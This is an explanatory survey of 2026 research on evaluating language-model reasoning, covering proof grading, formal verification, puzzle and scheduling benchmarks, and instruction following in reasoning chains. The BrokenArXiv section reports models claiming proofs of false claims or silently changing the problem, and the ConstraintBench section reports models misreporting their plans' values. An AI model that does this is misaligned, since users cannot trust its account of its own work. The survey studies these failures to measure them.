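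If the jury for USAMO 2026 was about as generous, its generosity would explain only a small part of the rise since 2025. But a few unearned points can make a single failed proof look like progress.

Systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (maker of the app RedNote), achieved the first perfect scores by AI at IMO 2026, according to the AFP story *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026). A company announcement, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (中华网, 2026), includes a statement from the IMO's president confirming Huawei's 42 points. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 in 2025, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026).

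A high mark for a submitted proof gives little information about the reasoning that led to it. The Nemotron system started with 384 attempts at each problem and generated about 707 million tokens to find and check the six proofs it submitted. During the search, two versions of the model each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks all 16 times.

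Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs from a separate set of problems. They counted a proof as correct if the model jury gave it 7 points.

| Judgments that must give full marks | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule suits a search because accepting a bad proof ends the work on that problem, while rejecting a good one only delays it. But even unanimous judgments can be wrong. One accepted proof used an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The two versions had given it full marks in all 16 judgments, and a third version did the same in eight more. More judgments from similar models would probably not have caught the mistake.

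### False claims from research papers

MathArena has since retired its contest benchmarks, including USAMO 2026, because models were scoring too high for the tests to separate them and might have seen the problems in training. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe three replacements based on recent research papers. One of them, BrokenArXiv, avoids the need to grade difficult proofs. A model has to try to prove a claim that a new paper has shown to be false, so any proof it offers must be wrong. A judge only needs to classify the response:

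- 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement
- 1 point for proving an altered statement without admitting the change
- 2 points for admitting to a change, an incomplete proof or an inability to prove the claim
- 3 points for saying that the claim is false

A model that always declined to give a proof would score 66.7%. In the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, so it must often have claimed a proof or changed the problem without saying so.

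None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the August edition claimed to have proved a false statement. In 77 responses the model identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it reported that it could not find a proof. This is good evidence that the model rarely claims to have a proof when asked to prove something false, but it does not show how often its proofs of true statements contain gaps.

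### Agreement between model graders and experts

A grader that gives a 6 instead of a 7 makes a smaller mistake than one that gives a 7 instead of a 0. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two graders, takes this into account by squaring the differences between their marks:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

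Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7.

| Grader | Marks | Exact matches | Average squared difference | Same, paired at random | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 7, 5 | 2 of 4 | 1.25 | 20.5 | 0.94 |
| B | 0, 7, 7, 7 | 3 of 4 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.50 |

Grader B matches the expert more often but has a much lower kappa, because it gave full marks to a worthless proof.

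Ospanov and colleagues used this measure for Trojan-Bench, a study from October 2026. They took reference solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems and added errors that should lose a chosen number of points, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

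None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, every model's kappa was below 0.70. With neither, the highest kappa was 0.53, because the models then had to work out a solution as well as mark the attempt. Some small models did better without the extra material, because when given the reference solution they failed to follow it and invented responses.

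Most of the models in a closer comparison of four were too generous. When each model marked every proof 16 times and its most common mark counted, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 1.3 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by 0.7 points. (These figures use the prompt that gave the highest kappas.)

The researchers improved some of the grades by having a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument is. An algorithm chooses which mark to examine next, favoring marks with high ratings and marks it has examined only a few times. This raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66.

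The study covers only 48 solutions to six problems, so modest differences in kappa may be due to chance. The planted errors also make the task unusual, because a faulty solution that closely follows the reference is easy to compare with it line by line, whereas a real contestant may take a completely different approach. The results are a reason to distrust exact marks from these models, but they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would grade.

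### Differences between correct proofs

Two proofs can both deserve 7 points even if one is much easier to read. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare correct proofs using ProofRank, a set of 382 competition problems. They first published the work in May 2026 and have since revised it. ProofRank has five measures:

- **Conciseness:** how little a strong model can shorten the proof without changing the argument.
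- **Computational ease:** how far the proof avoids long calculations and lists of cases.
- **Cognitive simplicity:** how easy the argument is to follow.
- **Diversity:** how many different techniques a model uses when it solves the same problem four times.
- **Adaptivity:** whether a model can solve the problem with a technique that the user requests.

The researchers compare two models on a problem only if both solved it correctly, since a wrong proof can be short and simple. To measure conciseness, they divide a proof's original length by its shortened length. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5, which is the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least concise model.

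Diversity is the entropy of the techniques used in a model's correct solutions. It is zero if all the solutions use the same technique, and one bit if four solutions are split evenly between two techniques.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and used the least calculation, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested technique. Most of the measures were only weakly related to accuracy. Prompts could change the style of a proof, but doing so often reduced correctness moderately.

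Apart from adaptivity, neither a high nor a low score on these measures is best for every reader. An expert may want the shortest proof, while a student may need the steps it leaves out. A language model also makes most of the comparisons, so the measures are more useful for choosing a model for a particular reader than for ranking models by quality.

### Translating steps into logic

A program can check whether a step follows from its premises if someone first translates them into formulas. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, applied this method to P-FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles with solutions written by people. Each step of a solution cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. One puzzle includes two premises about computer monitors:

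- Every monitor in the lab costs less than its original price: ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x))
- LG34 is a monitor in the lab: LabMonitor(LG34)

A step cites both premises and concludes that LG34 costs less than its original price, written Discounted(LG34). To test this, a program called a solver adds the opposite, ¬Discounted(LG34), to the premises and searches for a situation in which all three formulas are true. There is none, so the premises entail the step. If the step had cited only the first premise, the solver would have found a situation in which that premise and ¬Discounted(LG34) are both true because LG34 is not in the lab, and the step would have failed.

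Ansari and Liza had OpenAI's o3-mini translate the steps and used a solver called Z3 to check them. The 386 solutions contained 1,514 steps, of which Z3 could check 1,305. It found that 1,075 followed from the premises they cited and 230 did not. But 191 of the 230 followed from the puzzle's full set of premises, so in most cases the writer had probably cited too few premises. The researchers examined the other 39 by hand.

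| Source of the failure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inference | 21 | A premise denies that a song is classical music that Max listens to and also from the 12th century. The writer concludes that it is not from the 12th century. |
| Faulty translation | 11 | The puzzle's formulas treat "Wildfeed" as a property that something can have. The translation treats it as the name of one particular thing. |
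| Faulty annotation | 7 | A premise calls Bob a businessman, but the dataset's formula for it says only that he is a business person. |

In the first example, the premise rules out the combination of properties but does not determine which one is missing. The song could be from the 12th century if it were not classical music.

Treating all 230 failures as bad reasoning would have overstated the number of faulty inferences about elevenfold. Passing the check is not conclusive either. The researchers read 50 of the steps that passed and found 46 of the translations faithful to the original sentences.

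The dataset's own formulas were less reliable. Of 763 puzzles with a true-or-false answer and formulas a program could read, the researchers excluded 354 because the formulas did not support the labeled answer. A model that disagreed with such a label might have reasoned correctly.

People wrote all of these solutions. Ansari and Liza also cite VeriCoT, a system by Feng and colleagues that translates and checks the steps of model-written chains. It also depends on faithful translation, so a failed step needs the same kind of investigation.

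### Dependencies between steps

When each step cites its premises, researchers can also look for steps that nothing else uses. *DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) represents a solution as a graph with an arrow from each step to every later step that relies on it. A solution is "logically closed" if every step before the answer has at least one outgoing arrow. The perfect reasoning rate is the share of solutions that are logically closed and reach the right answer.

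The sound chain about Ana's pens and notebooks is logically closed. It would no longer be closed if it included the remark that her name reads the same backwards, since no later step uses that remark. Adding a final check that 7 pens and 2 notebooks cost 31 pounds would have the same effect, unless the answer cited the check. The measure therefore penalizes some useful checks as well as irrelevant remarks.

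The perfect reasoning rate can also miss faulty steps. The chain in which 24 replaces 21 and the division error then cancels the mistake would count as perfect reasoning, because it is logically closed and ends with the right answer. The rate measures whether a solution is free of unused steps more than whether its steps are valid.

The table shows results for two Gemini models on AIME 2025, with and without a reasoning chain before the response. The researchers graded only the response.

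| Model | Reasoning chain first | Right answer | Perfect reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes | 49.2% | 24.5% |

Both figures rose when the models reasoned before writing a response. The perfect reasoning rate rose proportionally more, perhaps because the models did more of their exploring beforehand. Many correct responses still contained a step that did not contribute to the solution.

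### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers such as Lean work on proofs written entirely in a formal language. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Lean proof is a graph of dependencies, in which the assumptions come first, each later step applies a rule or a proved result, and the last step is the statement to prove. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects circular arguments.

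A passed check means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, provided that the kernel works correctly and the proof adds no axioms of its own. No grader has to decide whether the argument is convincing. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Here are two ways to formalize the problem about Ana:

- There are whole numbers p and n such that 3p + 5n = 31 and p > n.
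- For all whole numbers p and n, if 3p + 5n = 31 and p > n, then p = 7 and n = 2.

The first is easy to prove by giving 7 and 2 as an example, but only the second rules out the possibility that Ana bought something else.

A mistake in the assumptions can make a statement trivial to prove. If someone replaces p > n with p = 2n, the equation becomes 11n = 31, which has no whole-number solution. Because the assumptions can then never hold together, Lean would accept a proof that Ana bought 100 pens. To guard against this in their own checks, Ansari and Liza first test whether the cited premises can all be true at once.

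MathArena's third research benchmark, ArXivLean, needs similar safeguards. A reviewer experienced in Lean compares each formal statement with the claim in the source paper, and a program called Comparator prevents a model from changing the statement's meaning. The September 2026 edition has 53 statements. Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of them, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have done best because it is better at coding, so a low score can reflect trouble with Lean as well as with mathematics. The reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs are reasonable to formalize, which leaves much of research mathematics untested.

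Researchers also use proof checkers on published human proofs. A mathematician reading a paper may fill in a small missing step without noticing, but Lean requires someone to write it out. Formalizing a published proof can therefore expose gaps and errors that readers missed, but it can be slow. In 2012, after about six years of work, Georges Gonthier and colleagues completed a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a 1963 result about finite groups, using the proof checker Coq.

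## Whether reasoning respects the constraints of a problem

The rules of many puzzles and schedules are simple enough for a program to check directly, without a proof language such as Lean. Researchers use these problems to test whether models keep to stated conditions. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, distinguish two kinds of condition:

- A **goal constraint** must hold in the final state. Ana's having more pens than notebooks is one.
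- An **invariant constraint** must hold in every state along the way, like a rule that a robot never enters a forbidden cell.

A solution can obey the rules for every move and still miss the goal, or reach the goal after breaking a rule. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) accidentally contains an example of the first fault, in a puzzle about measuring exactly 4 liters with a 3-liter jug and a 5-liter jug. Every move in the published solution is legal, but it stops with 2 liters in the small jug and 5 in the large one. Filling the small jug from the large one would leave the required 4 liters. The second fault, reaching the goal after an illegal state, is easier to overlook.

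### A river crossing checked step by step

Rosa and Tina are actors. Rosa's agent is Rob, and Tina's is Tom. All four must cross a river from the left bank to the right in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. Neither actor may be with the other's agent unless her own agent is there too. Six of the 16 ways to divide four people between two banks break this rule.

| Trip | Sound plan | Left / right afterwards | Faulty plan | Left / right afterwards |
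|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa and Rob cross | Tina, Tom / Rosa, Rob | Rosa and Rob cross | Tina, Tom / Rosa, Rob |
| 2 | Rob returns | Rob, Tina, Tom / Rosa | Rosa returns | Rosa, Tina, Tom / Rob |
| 3 | Rob and Tom cross | Tina / Rosa, Rob, Tom | Tina and Tom cross | Rosa / Rob, Tina, Tom |
| 4 | Tom returns | Tina, Tom / Rosa, Rob | Rob returns | Rosa, Rob / Tina, Tom |
| 5 | Tina and Tom cross | Nobody / all four | Rosa and Rob cross | Nobody / all four |

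Both plans get everyone across in five trips, so a check of the final state would pass both. But the faulty plan is invalid because it has one unsafe state, after trip 2, when Rosa is on the left bank with Tom and Rob is on the right.

Utsho and colleagues wrote a program that catches this. It reads the list of passengers for each trip and does the following:

1. Check that the boat carries at least one person and no more than it can hold.
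2. Check that every passenger is on the bank where the boat is.
3. Apply the safety rule to the people in the boat.
4. Move the passengers, then apply the safety rule to both banks.

The program rejects a plan at the first failed check. It accepts a plan if every trip passes and the left bank ends up empty. It would reject the faulty plan at trip 2, when it checks the banks.

Some puzzles need less checking than others. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) notes that whether a block-stacking move is legal depends only on what is at the top of a stack, whereas a river crossing requires checking both banks and the boat after every trip. In the crossing, for example, whether Rosa may return depends on where Rob and Tom are.

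The program receives only the submitted moves, so a model is not penalized for considering Rosa's return in its chain and then choosing Rob. A model can also make a sound deduction in its chain and then fail to use it in its answer. *SymStep* (2026) gives the example of a logic puzzle in which a model correctly works out that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its final answer.

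A fair test also needs a solvable puzzle. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models river crossings with more and more pairs and found that accuracy eventually fell to zero. The boat held three people in the puzzles with larger groups. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three cannot safely carry more than five pairs across. The largest puzzles therefore had no solution, and failing to solve them is not evidence of poor reasoning.

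### Six families of grid puzzles

Three larger studies appeared between February and April 2026. They predate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current models could score higher.

Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, tested nine models on 900 grid puzzles in March. There were six families of puzzle and three levels of difficulty, with 50 puzzles for each combination. Models received the rules and one solved example, and could write up to 100,000 tokens but could not run code. A program checked each finished grid and gave no partial credit. GPT-5 Mini had the best average at every level:

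| Puzzle | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | Join matching colors with paths that do not cross and that fill the grid | 66% | 22% | 2% |
| Bridges | Connect all the islands, giving each its stated number of bridges | 90% | 72% | 44% |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that uses the stated number of edges around each numbered cell | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Galaxies | Divide the grid into regions, each rotationally symmetric about a marked center | 58% | 0% | 0% |
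| Undead | Place monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, mirrors included, matches the clue | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Pattern | Fill in cells so that the runs in each row and column match the clues | 92% | 90% | 44% |
| Average | | 71% | 44% | 24% |

On hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 came second with 10%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 9%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that Loopy and Galaxies are hardest because a solver has to check a closed loop or a symmetric region as a whole. In Bridges, a solver can check much of the work one island at a time.

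Skilled people find the easy puzzles routine. The researchers cite an earlier benchmark in which a human expert solved every puzzle at comparable settings, but they did not test people in their own study.

### Counting errors and planting them

To find out why models failed, Maniparambil and colleagues first counted the errors in 750 reasoning chains by DeepSeek V3.2, covering every family except Loopy. GPT-5 Mini judged the chains, giving each up to three labels from a list of error types. The researchers concentrated on the 455 chains that ended in a wrong answer.

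Counting errors cannot show whether they caused the failure, so the researchers then planted errors themselves. They took roughly the first 15% of a correct solution, altered it to contain one type of error, and asked DeepSeek V3.2 to continue from there. Each condition used 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 Undead puzzles. With no planted error, the model solved 66.2% of the Bridges puzzles and 44.7% of the Undead ones.

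| Error | What the researchers planted | Share of failed chains | Change on Bridges | Change on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning | Two detours down a wrong path, each followed by a return | 33% | −4.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Losing track of the board | Wrong cells in the last three grids, with the list of moves left correct | 18% | −7.8 points | −11.7 points |
| Forgetting a constraint | One violation in the latest step | 4% | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
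| Premature commitment | A wrong path from the first move, cut off before any obvious violation | 32% | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |

Forgetting a constraint was rare, occurring in 2% to 7% of chains depending on the group, but deliberately introducing this error led to a drop of about 11 points. Repeated reasoning was common and had no statistically clear effect.

The researchers attribute the damage to how hard it is to notice a broken rule. If a model puts a fourth bridge on an island marked 3, the grid still matches the list of moves, so the model will find the mistake only if it compares the bridges with the island's number. But a miscopied grid doesn't match the list, which the model can sometimes use to recover.

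Common errors can also be results of failure rather than causes. The most frequent label, giving up, appeared in 76% of failed chains. No model gave up before writing about 22,000 tokens, and by then the attempt had usually gone wrong. Repeating the same line of reasoning may also be a sign that the model is stuck. A developer who tackled the most frequent errors first might therefore make the model more persistent without making it better at the puzzles.

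Planting an error measures the harm done each time it occurs, but deciding what to fix also depends on how often it occurs. If a model forgets a constraint in 4% of chains, and this lowers its chance of success by 11 points each time, preventing the error would raise overall accuracy by less than half a point. Preventing an error that occurs in 30% of chains and lowers the chance of success by 20 points would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points.

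The estimates for forgotten constraints have two weaknesses. A judge that overlooks broken rules would undercount them. Some of the planted violations also changed a clue, such as the number of monsters to place. A model that used the new number would be solving a different puzzle, so part of the 11-point drop may not be due to forgetting.

The experiment also does not prove that repetition is harmless, because with 300 puzzles per condition, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. On Undead, a control that added random material of similar length lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 9.0 points.

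### Supplying the constraints through tools

Maniparambil and colleagues also used 50 hard Bridges puzzles to test whether the model could solve more if it did not have to work out the constraints from the grid. They connected DeepSeek V3.2 to a program that kept track of the board and rejected illegal moves. On request, the program drew the board in text or reported facts about it, such as how many bridges each island still needed, which moves were legal and which islands were connected. It never suggested a move.

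| Tools available | Puzzles solved | Boards without rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Moves and a drawing of the board | 26% | 96% |
| Moves and a numerical summary | 46% | 100% |
| All tools | 50% | 100% |

The drawing contained all the information needed to work out the summary, but the model did better with the numbers. The researchers conclude from this and other tests that the main difficulty in Bridges is extracting constraints from the grid rather than reasoning with them.

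The results support only part of this conclusion. Even when the program supplied the constraints and blocked illegal moves, the model failed half the puzzles, so searching for a complete solution must also have been difficult. The improvement from 40% to 50% amounts to only five puzzles and could be due to chance. On medium puzzles, the full set of tools raised the score from 80% to 92%, or from 40 puzzles to 46.

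Reminding the model to check its work did not have the same benefit. With an instruction to verify each island's bridge count and fix any violations, the model solved 24% of the hard puzzles, compared with 40% without the instruction.

### Schedules, routes and budgets

Business planning problems also combine many constraints. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 such problems, 20 from each of ten fields such as vehicle routing and shift scheduling. The models had to produce each plan directly, without a solver. Gurobi, a commercial solver, had already found the best solution to every task, so all the tasks were solvable and the test avoided the flaw in the river crossing experiment.

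GPT-5.2-pro did best, satisfying every constraint in 65.0% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 49.0%. Plans that satisfied all the constraints reached between 89% and 96% of the best possible value on average, depending on the model. But GPT-5.2-pro met every constraint and came within 0.1% of the best value in only 30.5% of tasks.

Results varied widely between fields. On average, models satisfied all the constraints in 85.0% of tasks about where to open facilities, but in only 0.8% of tasks about assigning crews, which is one success in 120 attempts. The researchers sorted all 4,314 violations by type:

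| Type of violation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread constraints | 2,758 | A project plan gives tasks less time than they need |
| Invented entities | 691 | An item goes into bin "b2-1", which does not exist |
| Rules understood but broken | 615 | A valid delivery route ignores a customer's time window |
| Missed budgets and limits | 105 | A plan opens too many facilities for the budget |
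| Other | 145 | |

Misread constraints make up 64% of the total, but they all come from project planning and crew assignment. One bad plan can break the same rule many times, so the figure does not mean that 64% of failed plans contained a misreading.

The researchers also inferred these causes from the finished plans, without examining the reasoning chains. All six models made tasks too short in nearly every project planning problem, but an unclear convention for counting periods could produce the same pattern. For example, a two-period task that starts in period 3 finishes in period 4 if the finishing period counts as working time, and in period 5 if it does not.

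The models' own summaries were not a reliable check. Each model misreported the cost, profit or other value of its plan in at least 20 of the 200 tasks.

### Abrupt failure on longer puzzles

In April, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including river crossing, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, each at several levels of difficulty. Across all the tests, GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. These two remained reliable on river crossings, while the other four often failed from the second level onward. Sudoku was much harder, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest puzzle.

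Models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them. They also gave the wrong positions for pieces or produced plans that stopped early. Longer chains did not reliably help on the harder puzzles.

The average pass rate fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. Utsho and colleagues had predicted that a model following a genuine procedure would get worse gradually, while one relying on familiar patterns would fail abruptly. They interpret the sharp drop as evidence of brittle reasoning.

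Their own formula for compounding errors suggests another explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves a model could get wrong. A model that follows the right procedure but gets each move right only 99% of the time would solve 73% of puzzles with 5 disks and 0.6% of those with 9.

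A careful person who makes occasional slips would show the same pattern, so the sharp drop shows that a model is unreliable over long sequences, but not that it lacks a procedure. To show that it lacks one, researchers would need to look at where the errors occur and whether the model can correct them.

### Misreading, missing tools or faulty reasoning

One possible explanation for all these results is that the models reason well enough but cannot easily read the format of the problem. A language model receives a two-dimensional grid as a single line of tokens, which may not match the cells. Maniparambil and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the puzzles as lists of integers, with more regular tokens for each cell. Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy across the three levels rose from 58% to 95% on Bridges and from 5% to 37% on Galaxies. The rules and solutions had not changed,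 so many of its original failures must have depended on the format.

The new format lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Undead from 44% to 18%, so it did not help everywhere. A low score in one format is therefore weak evidence of a general inability, but there may be no single format fair to every model and puzzle.

Misreading and faulty logic can also occur together. *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) studied puzzles in which a player draws a path through a grid while obeying rules about the cells around it. People solved 98% of a sample, while o4-mini, the best model tested, solved 15.8% of the full test set. The researchers read 48 failed solutions by an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 in which the path was properly drawn but broke a rule. They found logical errors in 36, misread grids in 26 and careless shortcuts in 23. Many had more than one of these faults, so better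 input alone would probably not have fixed them all.

A related reply is that models should be allowed to use tools, as people do. This is reasonable if the aim is a good schedule, and Tso and colleagues agree that having a model write the problem in a form a solver can use is usually more reliable. Tests without tools measure whether a model can keep track of constraints by itself, which matters when no solver is available or an answer is needed quickly.

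Tools help only if the model describes the problem correctly. *Vis2State* (November 2026) gives the example of a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a goal. A model reasoning directly from the picture misplaced the goal, missed a wall and proposed two pushes. When it first wrote down the positions of everything and then searched with code, it found that the puzzle needed at least four. But the written positions can also be wrong, and the code will then solve the wrong puzzle. The same could happen with the misread constraints in ConstraintBench if a model copied its misreading into a solver.

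Checking every step against the clues can help separate misreading from faulty deduction. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking on logic puzzles, using the solver Z3 to check its steps. When they penalized contradictions but did not reward new deductions, the model solved 61.4% of the puzzles. In its failed chains, 82% of the steps Z3 could read were valid. Adding a reward for new deductions raised accuracy to 73.7% and that share to 99%.

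Those later chains failed even though almost every step passed. They averaged about 9 steps, compared with 22 in successful chains, so some may have stopped before determining the answer. Others may have started from a misread clue, which Z3 would not detect because it checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues.

Zhong and colleagues reduce a similar risk by dividing the work between two models. One lists the constraints after reading only the question, and the other then translates the chain. A single model that read the question and the chain together might leave out a constraint that the chain had broken.

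## Whether models follow instructions about how to reason

An instruction about how to reason sets the form of the chain without changing the correct answer, unlike the rules of a river crossing, which determine which plans are correct. A user might ask a model to work out Ana's purchase in Spanish, in fewer than 80 words or without commas. The sound five-step chain about Ana would fail the last instruction because it contains commas, while a chain full of errors could pass if it had none.

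In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show a typical failure. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. The model began its reasoning by noting that the user wanted responses under five words. That remark alone exceeded the limit, though the model went on to give the right answer.

### Checking compliance with a program

ReasonIF has 300 questions from mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. Each comes with one of six kinds of instruction about the reasoning chain. A program finds the chain by its start and end markers, then checks a single property of it.

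| Instruction | Questions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only in a given language | 52 | The language, using an identification tool |
| Stay under a word limit | 53 | The number of words |
| End with an exact disclaimer | 49 | The closing words |
| Use JSON, a structured data format | 47 | The format |
| Use only capital letters | 43 | Whether there are lowercase letters |
| Use no commas | 56 | Whether there are commas |

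The score is the share of chains that comply:

score = number of chains that comply / number of chains

A long chain with one comma fails, just like a chain with a hundred. This scoring hides partial success, but it makes the check easy to repeat. Programs are also more reliable than judges for rules of this kind. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both with human annotators. On length limits, a single judge agreed with the annotators in 71.2% of cases, and a script in all of them.

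A model can also comply by accident. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit at the 20th percentile of the lengths of chains written without a limit, so a model that ignores the limit will still meet it about 20% of the time.

The actual limits came from gpt-oss-120b, which usually wrote the shortest chains of the models tested. A model that normally writes longer chains would meet those limits less than 20% of the time by chance, so a score of 20% could mean that it had shortened its chains somewhat.

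The language instruction has a similar baseline. The required language is English in 14 of the 52 cases, so a model that always reasons in English would score 27%.

### Compliance in the chain and in the response

Kwon and colleagues tested six open-weight models because developers of closed models do not provide raw reasoning chains. On average, 15.6% of chains followed the instructions about how to reason. When the models wrote out their reasoning in the response under the same instructions, compliance rose to 57.3%. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance in the response, at 78.7%, compared with 25.0% in its chains.

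No model's reasoning chain ever followed the instructions to use JSON or capital letters. Lack of skill does not fully explain this, since gpt-oss-120b followed the JSON instruction in its response 75% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The other models all scored above 27% for language, but a model could score close to 27% by always reasoning in English.

The models might have misunderstood which text the instruction applied to. To test this, the researchers gave three models a prompt that named the markers around the reasoning chain, but this made no significant difference.

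Compliance was lower on harder questions. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its compliance in the chain on questions from five sources, ranging from grade school arithmetic to AIME problems. The correlation averaged 0.78 across models. But each model's correlation is based on only five points, and the length of the chains explains part of it for some models. Adjusting for length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1.

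Telling a model that its chain had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised average compliance by 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. The gain was largest for word limits, but it may not reflect better compliance there, because models often wrote shorter chains on the second attempt anyway.

The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 238 examples with chains that mostly followed their instructions. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Another 715 examples raised the score to 0.44 but lowered accuracy to 0.68. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to its training examples.

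Later studies found very different rates. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, tested models on eight instructions, such as numbering each sentence or leaving out a given word. On a scale from 0 to 1, average compliance was 0.08 for Qwen3-32B, 0.03 for OLMo-3.1-32B and 0.50 for GLM-5.2, a much larger model. Not all reasoning models therefore have low compliance, but three models are too few to show whether size or training made the difference.

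*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on IFEval, a benchmark of simple rules such as word counts and required keywords. Before any extra training, the models followed 34% to 42% of the rules in the reasoning chain and 58% to 92% in the response. Some of the compliance in the chain may be accidental. For example, a chain that repeats a request for a certain keyword will contain that keyword.

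### Instructions not to reason

Users can also ask a model to answer without reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested this on six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They turned off each model's reasoning mode, or used the lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off, and examined any text before the final answer. A judge decided whether the text contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five human annotators agreed with the judge 98.8% of the time on average.

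The table shows how often the models still wrote out an inference.

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off or at its lowest | Also told to answer without any reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The instruction hardly affected accuracy on yes-or-no questions. On open-ended mathematics, it lowered accuracy by an average of about 15 percentage points in the five models whose reasoning mode the researchers could switch off completely. This fits the argument from computational complexity that models need written steps for some problems.

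The form of the question also affects whether a model writes out its reasoning. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions in two other forms and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off. The model wrote out an inference for 87% of the multiple-choice questions and 90% of the open-ended ones, but for 37% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct.

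### Effects of reasoning on the response

Reasoning can also affect how well a model follows instructions about its response. Two studies from May 2025 found that it often does harm.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that each come with one to three rules for the response. A rule might set a maximum length or require a closing phrase. The study reports the share of responses that follow every rule and the average share of rules followed. A response that follows two rules out of three scores 0 on the first measure and 2/3 on the second.

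The best of the 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in 50.7% of its responses and averaged 67.1% on the second measure. The rules also lowered the share of answers it got right from 71.4% to 64.3%.

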